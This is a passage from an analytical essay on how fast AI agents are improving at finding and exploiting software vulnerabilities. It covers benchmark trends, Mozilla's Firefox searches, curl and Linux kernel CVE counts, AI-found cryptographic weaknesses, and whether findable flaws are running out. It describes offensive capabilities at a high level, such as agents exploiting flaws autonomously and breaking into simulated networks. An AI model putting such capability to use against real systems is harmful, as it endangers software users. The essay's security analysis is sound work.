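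The highest possible score on a benchmark is known if the answer key is right. Even so, Ho and colleagues note that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve. On a 100-question test, the difference between one right answer and two could easily be luck, but in the logistic formula it corresponds to 0.7 units of ability.

In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis studied how much of an S-curve a forecaster needs to see to estimate its ceiling. They fitted curves to some 35,000 sets of simulated data. As a rule of thumb, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence, if each data point was accurate to within 10% and the data covered the curve at least up to its midpoint, where growth starts to slow.

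Epidemiologists face the same problem. In a 2020 PNAS paper, Mario Castro and colleagues fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to COVID-19 cases in Spain. Even after growth in new infections had begun to slow, they could not establish from the fit when new infections would peak. The same uncertainty appeared with error-free simulated data, so better data would not have solved the problem. Small differences in the growth rate compound, so forecasts that agree for a few days soon diverge.

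A known reason for a slowdown also doesn't establish when it will happen. Early in 2025, AI companies said they could keep increasing the computing power used to train reasoning models at the same rate for only another year or two, and Epoch AI suggested that progress might soon slow as a result. Almost two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 was above the trend, so although the limit may be real, it had not yet slowed the index's rise.

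### How past forecasts turned out

Most people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
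| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come |

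The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low on both tests in the table, though the forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

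Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

Two of the mistakes Todd admits to concern the shape of the curve. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The logistic formula puts these steps at 0.7 and 0.8 units. Going from 10% to 12%, also a gain of two percentage points, is a step of only 0.2 units.

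Over a longer period, many forecasts were instead too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. The archive lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often optimists were wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records hits, but its predictions were chosen for being high-profile. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one came true and the other four were too optimistic.

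The recent run of underestimates is strong evidence against AI leveling off by 2026. It is much weaker evidence about a plateau in 2028 or 2030, because progress up to now would have looked the same with or without one. Someone who predicts every year that growth will slow the next year will underestimate progress each time until the slowdown arrives. Most of the underestimates also cover the same 18 months and share a cause, the assumption that the faster progress would not last, so they are not independent and amount to far fewer separate failures than the raw count.

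Nearly all of these forecasts were also about capability. They are a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop getting better at finding vulnerabilities or proving theorems, but they have little bearing on Chauvin's forecast, which is about how many vulnerabilities are left to find in code that Mythos Preview has already reviewed.

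## How fast models have improved at finding vulnerabilities

In early 2024, a language model could carry out single steps of a search for vulnerabilities that a person had planned. By May 2026, a model could search almost unaided through code that experts had examined for years, and about nine in ten of the findings that outside firms checked were real. Better models account for only part of this improvement, because developers also built better scaffolds and paid for more searching.

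### How an agent searches code

An AI agent is a model running in software that lets it open files, run programs and choose its next step. To look for vulnerabilities, it reads part of a program and looks for possible flaws, such as a function that copies a user's name without checking its length, which could cause a buffer overflow. It then traces where the name comes from, since an earlier check may already reject long names. If it finds no such check, it writes a test that supplies a long name and runs it on an isolated copy of the program. If the program crashes, the agent saves the test, checks that it has not found the same bug before, and writes a report with the location, the cause and how to reproduce the crash. If the program doesn't crash, the agent revises its hypothesis or drops it.

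Testing accounts for much of the difference in how useful AI security reports are. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Firefox's developer Mozilla, open-source projects mostly knew these reports as "unwanted slop" until early 2026. A plausible false report takes almost no effort to produce but a lot of work to refute. Mozilla says this changed once scaffolds could create and run reproducible tests and discard any reported bugs they could not reproduce.

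Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. The security company AISLE built one that doesn't let the model choose where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* explains that the scaffold gives the model every file separately, then checks the suspected vulnerabilities in a second pass. Using the smallest and cheapest GPT-5.4 model on 100 files at a time, it can scan a thousand-file program in ten minutes. Some projects also involve people. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme to help open-source maintainers, security engineers review the models' findings before they reach the maintainers.

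### From single steps to whole searches

Lbath and colleagues rank systems by how much of the work a person still has to do, and they count a level as reached only when most of the results hold up. On this scale, models in early 2024 mostly performed predefined steps, such as writing the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests. Later that year, the first agents planned whole searches, though a person still had to set up each target or step in when the agent got stuck. Some of the flaws these agents found were new and received CVE records.

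In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Valentine (2025), co-founder of the AI code scanning company ZeroPath, reported in March 2025 that new models had brought almost no gain since the previous summer. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had quickly pushed scores on ZeroPath's internal test towards the maximum. Two later Claude updates brought small improvements, but no other new model, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a significant difference to the test scores or to the developers' success at finding new bugs. The scanner had improved a lot through ordinary engineering.

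Valentine suspected that AI companies had trained their models on the answers to public benchmarks, that the benchmarks were too much like exam questions, or that the models had learned to sound clever in conversation. Even when ZeroPath told the models to report only problems that affected a running product, they kept reporting "potential" ones.

The stall did not last. In May 2025, two months after ZeroPath's report, a security researcher used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, an episode told by Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Lbath and colleagues list what came next:

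| Date | System | Human help | Reports that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit, a research agent | Some | 94% |
| June 2025 | XBOW, a commercial agent | None during the search, but staff reviewed reports before sending them | 72% of 886 |
| August 2025 | An agent for Android apps | None | 97% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years | None | 90.6% of 1,752 |

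In 2025 AI systems also found and patched flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers had planted the vulnerabilities in open-source projects, so Lbath and colleagues treat the results as a benchmark, not as evidence about real software. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating went beyond anything in the table by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in other companies' systems, working over days to weeks without human direction.

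ZeroPath's observation may have been accurate for its own product. Scores on its internal test were already close to the maximum, so a better model could barely raise them. That cannot explain why its developers found no more new bugs than before, but the scaffold might. Valentine complained about reports of "potential" problems, the kind that later scaffolds tested and discarded. Either way, one company's flat results over about seven months were a poor guide to progress over the next seven.

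The percentages in the table give the share of reports that were right. They don't count the flaws an agent missed, so a system could reach 97% by reporting only the obvious ones. The progress is in the falling need for human help and the harder targets. The percentages also depend on who judges the reports. The curl maintainers agreed that 91% of the reports from Anthropic's scanning service described real bugs, almost exactly the rate for Mythos Preview, but accepted only one in nine as a vulnerability.

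### Test scores and time horizons

Scores on CyberGym, the test built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities, rose quickly. Tech Jack Solutions lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, 65% for Sonnet 4.6, 67% for Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The scores may not be comparable, because testers used different set-ups. If they are, the rise from 51% to 83% corresponds to a gain of about 1.6 units of ability in the logistic formula. Another gain in ability of the same size would raise the score only to about 96%, less than half the previous increase in percentage points.

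Cybench, an older test, consists of tasks from hacking contests. The hardest task took teams of experts nearly 25 hours. According to AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17% of the tasks in early 2025. A year later, Opus 4.6 solved practically all of them when given 30 tries at each, and Mythos Preview then solved all of them on the first try. By then, Anthropic no longer considered Cybench useful for tracking progress.

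Scores on newer tests are also getting closer to the maximum. OpenAI ran its models on two such tests, which require them to turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen some of these old flaws in training, so it also tested Astra on new material. The same worry applies to CyberGym because descriptions and fixes of past vulnerabilities are public.

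The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its tasks more private and has the longest record. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by late 2025 models completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. They had also begun to complete tasks that usually require ten years' experience.

AISI estimates time horizons as METR does, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives its latest figures. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or almost tripled in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold rise in a year. That period includes the months in which ZeroPath saw hardly any change. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and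 5.0 months. But AISI timed people on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. Its tasks had become too easy. Only six take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is low for a modern agent. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

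AISI has since relied more on simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over, a task that involves more than finding flaws. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no route that the designers left open on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but on 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both newer models had solved it in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

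The test was easier than hacking a real company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make it hard to attribute the result to an easy test.

### Firefox, searched twice

Benchmarks made of old flaws cannot show how many new ones a better model would find in real code. Mozilla searched nearly the same Firefox code twice within a few months, which allows a rare comparison. The search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in version 148, and the one with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in version 150, released in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

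The first search, with Opus 4.6, found 22 bugs, less than 8% of the 293 that the two searches found in total. As at curl, a low first count was a poor guide to how many bugs remained.

Mozilla changed more than the model between the two searches. Its engineers had been working on AI bug-finding since February and had improved their scaffold, and Mozilla credits "other AI models" as well as Mythos Preview. It may also have paid for a much larger search. Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 31 a year earlier, according to *Hardening Firefox at Machine Speed*. Without the 271, about 150 remain, almost five times the earlier figure, which suggests Mozilla was also searching harder in other ways.

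Nobody can say how much of the twelvefold rise is due to Mythos Preview without a test that runs Opus 4.6 in the newer scaffold, on version 148, with the same budget. But the second search probably did more than collect easy bugs that the first had missed. Mozilla's published sample of 12 bugs includes errors that depend on the timing of messages between parts of the browser, and timing errors are among the few kinds that Chauvin considers hard to spot.

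Mozilla found no kind of bug that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. It also saw no bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found. On that evidence, the model had caught up with the best researchers in the kinds of bugs it could find, and its advantage was how much code it could examine.

### Model or scaffold?

The Linux kernel work at Arizona State University comes closer to separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. According to WeLiveSecurity, Yan Shoshitaishvili, who leads the work, compared his team's results with the 479 kernel flaws that the Washington Post had credited to Mythos in June 2026. His undergraduate students initially found around 300, and the team attributed the gap to the workflows around Mythos. Building similar workflows around three older GPT models doubled the count, and training the models on known vulnerabilities then multiplied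 it by about 1.7.

Only the doubling can be credited to the scaffold alone, because the training changed the models themselves. Even before that training, older models in a good scaffold exceeded the Mythos figure. This doesn't show that they are better than Mythos, because the two teams may have spent different amounts and set different standards for what counts as a flaw, and nobody has reported running Mythos in the students' scaffold.

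Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, compared models using a simple scaffold whose only real engineering was a loop that stopped the model from finding the same bug again. According to AI Beat (2026), Carlini confirmed far more kernel vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 than with earlier Claude models. In a talk quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Carlini said of one type of serious kernel flaw, "I have never found one of these in my life before", and added that he now had several.

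Better models and better scaffolds appear to be partly interchangeable. AISI rated GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, about as good as Mythos Preview. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding. But a better scaffold helps little when the model cannot recognise the flaw, which may be why cheaper models did badly on large C programs in *HoF-Bench*.

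A pause in new models would therefore not immediately stop the gains. But nobody knows how often what the Arizona State team did could be repeated, because the team may have already made the most obvious improvements.

### Cheaper models and cheaper finds

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by several months. Lbath and colleagues estimate the lag at 7.6 months (95% interval 5.4 to 10.0), based on the best scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

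The delay looks longer on real software. Open-weight models first matched an expert's accuracy without help in October 2026, about 14 months after the first system of any kind did so. But that date depends on when someone documented such a use. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and it built complete attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

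If the leading models stopped improving tomorrow, the models that most people can afford would keep getting better for several months. So the yield of vulnerabilities could keep rising after the leading models had levelled off.

The same work also becomes cheaper when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A task that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and one that cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2. These savings are in addition to a general fall in AI prices.

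The cost of a valid finding depends heavily on how much checking is included. Paina and colleagues' runs produced a thousand unchecked findings for $4 to $20. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs turned up several dozen findings besides the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, at a few hundred dollars per finding. In June 2026 the security company RunSybil reported reproducing top results from DARPA's contest for $600, with models anyone could use. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will keep falling, eventually by a factor of 4.7 a year.

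None of these sums covers all the human work. Carlini had several hundred crashes that nobody had yet checked, and the Arizona State team found flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes. When people can't keep up, the number of published vulnerabilities can level off while the models are still finding more.

### From coding errors to mathematical designs

Nearly all of these vulnerabilities are coding mistakes that make a program do something its developers did not intend. A cryptographic system can be insecure even if its code is correct, because its security depends on the assumption that a mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and that assumption can be wrong. AI began to find weaknesses of this kind in November 2026.

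Early that month Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. This is an old version of RSA, a widely used cryptographic system that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such numbers together.

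On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice systems rely on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). Lean has checked the proofs.

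The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. One example of quasi-polynomial growth is n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, while 2^n is about 10^301. A reduction on this scale would be a major mathematical advance, but 10^30 steps would still be far too many to carry out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards based on lattices, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

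These results count against the premise that capability will rise too slowly to reach the harder cases, since Chauvin had listed weaknesses in cryptographic protocols among the few kinds that are hard to find. Scanning all the world's code for programming errors would also leave weaknesses in the underlying mathematics undiscovered. A serious one would affect every program that relied on the same cryptographic system, and developers would have to replace that system everywhere rather than correct a few lines of code.

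On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to their latest findings, which they did not consider an immediate threat to the public. Outside cryptographers therefore cannot yet judge how deep those weaknesses go, or whether a human specialist would have found them with enough time.

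## Is the supply of findable vulnerabilities shrinking?

Public records for 2026 give no sign that people and AI systems are running out of vulnerabilities to find, but at this stage the records would look much the same if they were. A much better search method finds many old flaws at first, whether the supply is almost endless or will be gone in two years. Better evidence comes from projects that several tools have searched one after another, and from the rate at which developers add new flaws.

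### Sparse or plentiful?

In May 2014 Schneier asked in The Atlantic whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. US intelligence agencies were keeping some of the flaws they found secret to use for spying, and the answer affected how much good it would do to report them. Fixing one vulnerability makes the next attack noticeably harder if a program has only a few, but if it has thousands, an attacker can use another. Schneier thought at the time that vulnerabilities were probably plentiful, but he wanted the agencies to report them anyway.

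Dan Geer, another security expert, addressed the question that August in a speech at the Black Hat conference. He proposed that the US government buy newly found vulnerabilities at ten times what anyone else would pay, then publish them all so that developers could fix them. The plan could work only if vulnerabilities were scarce enough, and Geer believed they were. If they were plentiful, the government would keep paying and software would hardly get safer.

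Two studies had already looked for evidence that the supply was shrinking. In 2005 Eric Rescorla used a US government database to see how often people reported vulnerabilities in particular versions of four operating systems. Developers rarely add features to an old version, so if people were running out of flaws to find, reports should have become rarer as the version aged. Rescorla found no clear decline.

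A year later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find a decline, in OpenBSD. They traced reported vulnerabilities back to the version that introduced each one, covering 15 versions and seven and a half years, so they could separate the flaws present at the start from those developers added later. The original flaws made up 62% of the total, and people reported them less often over time. But the decline was slow, and the median original flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

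OpenBSD may be unusual, because its developers are known for auditing their code line by line. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. If more people search, the number of vulnerabilities found can hold steady even as the supply shrinks, and if people lose interest, the number can fall even when many remain. Lbath and colleagues still treat the question as open.

The answer also depends on how fast people can search. A program with a thousand flaws has plenty for a team that finds ten a year, but not for one that fixes 271 in a single release, as Mozilla did in April 2026. Schneier, who leaned towards "plentiful" in 2014, now expects AI to run out of vulnerabilities to find eventually.

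### The record for 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records added to the CVE catalogue from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number almost quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Every class of vulnerability contributed to the rise.

The share of scored records rated Critical or High, the top two severity levels, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in which organisations issued the records does not fully explain this. With the mix of issuers held fixed, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest period. It had therefore been rising for years, but it rose faster in 2026.

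From July to October, searchers also reported severe bugs that had been in the code for at least ten years at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate, depending on the kind of software. Most of that increase came from the overall rise in records, but the share of such bugs among records with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most of the flaws in the Linux kernel, but only 2 to 3% of the other flaws.

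None of this suggests that the supply is running out, but a much better tool would find many old bugs at first even if few would remain afterward.

The severity figures are also hard to interpret because a flaw's severity depends on what an attacker could do with it, while the forecast is about how hard flaws are to find. A careless mistake on a login page may be critical and easy to find. Searchers could therefore use up the easy flaws without the share of serious flaws falling.

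### More searchers and generous counting

Many more people were looking for vulnerabilities. Among records that name a finder, the number of different finders rose 2.6-fold, from 3,987 to 10,326, while the number of records rose 2.1-fold. The average finder therefore had about a fifth fewer records than a year earlier. This is probably because so many of the finders were new, though it could also mean that flaws were getting scarcer. People and organisations with no previous credits received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025.

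Companies also searched their own code harder. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose 1.6-fold. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two thirds of the total increase, so a change of practice at a few organisations can shift the total.

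The kernel's developers, for example, published 432 CVE records in two days in July, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). The kernel runs in everything from watches to supercomputers, so its developers often can't tell whether a bug endangers someone. Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but does not assign the records, explains in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that when the developers are unsure, they presume it does. A critic in the same mailing-list thread (*Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, 2026) suggested that the batch might contain one security problem and hundreds of corrected typos in comments. Wheeler says typos do not get records, but a CVE record for the kernel is clearly weaker evidence of danger than one for curl.

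It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which accounts for about 4% of the total increase. AI's true share must be larger, since more than half of all records name no finder and few of the others mention a tool, but the catalogue doesn't show whether it is 10% or 90%.

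### Firefox after the big search

Vulnerability totals for all software mix code that people have searched many times with code that nobody had searched before. A better test is to search the same program again with a stronger tool and see whether it finds fewer vulnerabilities.

When Mozilla did this with Firefox, the second search found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities as the first. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 flaws from the first search and 180 of the 271 from the second as high severity, or about two thirds each time. The second search was evidently not just finding minor flaws that the first had left behind.

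Even so, Holley, writing for Mozilla in April, concluded that "the defects are finite" and that developers could now find them all. Holley argues that people divide software like Firefox into modules so that a person can understand each part, which limits how complicated a bug can be. A model that matches the best human researchers should then be able to find every kind of bug.

This is plausible, but it was too early to know in April. A model that can find every kind of bug may still not find every bug, because a search can miss a flaw many times before finding it. The claim would gain support if a stronger model searched the same code with the same budget and found very little. Fewer security fixes in later Firefox releases would be weaker evidence, because Mozilla may not have kept searching as hard as it did that spring.

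### curl, release by release

The curl project counts the vulnerabilities that each release fixes. Stenberg's release notes give these figures, with the last row taken from his announcement of the October release:

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the last release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
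| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 42 | 22 | 15.7 |

In April Stenberg predicted that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. These four releases alone fixed 57.

Curl's maintainers, worn out by vulnerability reports, accepted none during July, and Stenberg expected a backlog to arrive once they started again. The break probably made the September release's count of 9 fixes too low and the October release's count of 22 too high. Together, the two releases fixed 31 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or 8.3 every 30 days. That is slightly below the June rate and well above April's, so the yield has been roughly level since early summer.

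After Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, the security company AISLE said that "the easy bugs are long gone", as quoted by SecurityWeek. According to AISLE, the remaining bugs are in places people forget about, such as code for old protocols. If that is right, curl is a good example of a project where searchers still find plenty of vulnerabilities after the easy ones are gone. One of the October flaws was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high.

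Stenberg gives two signs that a project is approaching zero bugs: younger vulnerabilities and fewer bug fixes. The second seems to have appeared since April, but the developers were also doing less work overall, partly because of the summer break. They fixed 5.8 bugs a day in the run-up to the April release and 4.3 a day before the September one, while commits (recorded changes to the code) fell from 10.6 to 7.5 a day. Bug fixes therefore made up at least as large a share of their work as before.

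The best evidence that curl is running out of findable vulnerabilities is that its maintainers accepted so few from Anthropic's scanning service in November. But this was only one scan, and the maintainers judged its findings by a stricter standard than before.

### The Linux kernel

The kernel's numbers have risen more steeply than curl's. From version 6.9 to version 6.19, each release fixed about 500 vulnerabilities. By September 2026, the figure was close to 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). The generous counting rule makes all these numbers larger, but it does not explain the increase, because the developers adopted it before version 6.9.

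Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) notes that most of these flaws are minor and that many are in old or obscure drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices. Searchers may have cleaned up the important code and moved on to the rest, or cheap AI searches may now cover code that nobody had bothered to read.

A search by OpenAI suggests that the important code still has many vulnerabilities. Its models picked out the 7% of the Linux kernel that looked most promising, about 2.8 million lines, and found 1,724 vulnerabilities there, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). For 948 of these, the models also produced a working attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, though only 21 of the attacks worked against the hardened version of Linux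 that Google uses for a hacking contest. OpenAI announced this in November, months after Mythos and the team at Arizona State University had each found hundreds of flaws in the kernel. The other 93% of the code probably has fewer flaws per line, since the models chose the most promising part, so the kernel's total can't be extrapolated from this count.

Duplicate reports are the clearest sign of depletion. By spring 2026, two people were reporting the same bug to the Linux kernel's security team almost every day, which had never happened before. The team was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned people who find bugs with AI that others have probably found the same ones (quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). The kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already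 public. Other projects also get duplicates. Lbath and colleagues note that in October three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

But most of these people use the same handful of models, which makes the duplicates much weaker evidence. Suppose the kernel has 10,000 flaws, and a popular model easily spots 200 of them. Its users will keep reporting those 200 until someone fixes them, and the duplicates will provide no evidence about the other 9,800. So the duplicates suggest only that the kernel may be running short of flaws that current models find easily, and a new model could start finding others within weeks.

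### Where new flaws come from

The supply depends on how fast developers add flaws as well as how fast searchers find them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, suspects that people are now reporting bugs faster than developers write them. If so, the long backlog will eventually run out. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that developers would have to check new code just as carefully before accepting it, or AI would help them add bugs faster.

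Some new flaws come from fixes. In a study of 4,080 security fixes that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. At that rate, a kernel release with 2,000 fixes would leave about 140 flaws partly unfixed. The study dates from 2017, when people wrote the fixes, and AI may do better or worse. Stenberg finds that the new tools sometimes suggest incomplete or "downright buggy" fixes. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from one of its systems had to be withdrawn, though incomplete fixes can go unnoticed.

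Haste makes this worse. In Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, a user named Artem Tashkinov complains that the kernel's developers released versions 7.0.4, 7.0.5 and 7.0.7 within days of one another. The developers had to deal with incomplete fixes, fixes that broke something else, and flaws that outsiders had published without warning.

AI also writes a growing share of new code. Mozilla says this could make programs too complicated for people to understand, so that bugs become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. That would undermine Holley's main reason for thinking developers can find every bug, which was that people design programs so that others can understand them.

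Much existing software also remains unsearched. Outsiders can read the source code of Firefox, curl and Linux, but not that of most commercial programs. The owners of those programs can scan them, and the sharp rise in records from vendors suggests that many have begun to. Other owners have not, or no longer exist. Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras, is a harder case because many devices never receive updates. Searching this software increases the number of flaws that searchers can still find, though it creates no new ones. Models can already find bugs without source code, as agents tested by Kim and colleagues did in Windows components.

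### What reduces the supply

Developers can keep many flaws from reaching users by checking code before they accept it. An AI tool called Sashiko now reviews every change submitted to the Linux kernel's mailing list. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*, Torvalds says its reviews are sometimes poor but quite often find real problems. Curl's developers also run AI tools on new code.

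These checks could make future yields misleading. If developers run a model on every change before release, the flaws that get through will be the ones that model tends to miss. Someone who later scans the released code with the same model will find almost nothing, even though developers are still adding flaws. Finding out how many they are adding would require a different or better tool.

A more thorough method is to write software in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, which prevents whole classes of memory errors, including buffer overflows. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, after developers at Google began writing much of the new code in such languages. Lbath and colleagues reviewed 15 protective measures and rated the evidence as strong only for this one. However, it mostly helps with new code. Models can translate old programs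 into Rust, but so far only those of up to a few thousand lines.

Developers can also delete code, which removes its flaws without anyone having to find them. Some kernel developers have proposed removing old parts of the kernel, mainly in networking, because that is less work than dealing with the reports about them. OpenSSH is a program for logging in to remote computers, and Anthropic says it used Claude to remove a fifth of the code that an attacker can reach before logging in.

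Gaynor's method of replacing an unsafe way of doing something throughout a program has the same advantage. Gaynor judged that it suited six of the ten most common causes of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025. Machine-checked proofs can also rule out certain flaws in some programs.

### Found but not fixed

A vulnerability remains a danger until someone fixes it, and in many cases nobody has. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix in different programmes:

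| Programme | How reports reached the developers | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero (Google's human researchers), 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz (Google's fuzzing service), within 90 days | Built into projects' own work | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot (a kernel fuzzing system), within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
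| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, up to June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Developers fixed only 5 to 26% of the bugs that outsiders reported in bulk. Some of these shares will rise, because many of the AI reports are recent. The programmes also differ in how serious and accurate their reports are, so bulk reporting may not be the main cause of the low shares. The problem is older than language models, since the syzbot figures are from 2019 to 2023.

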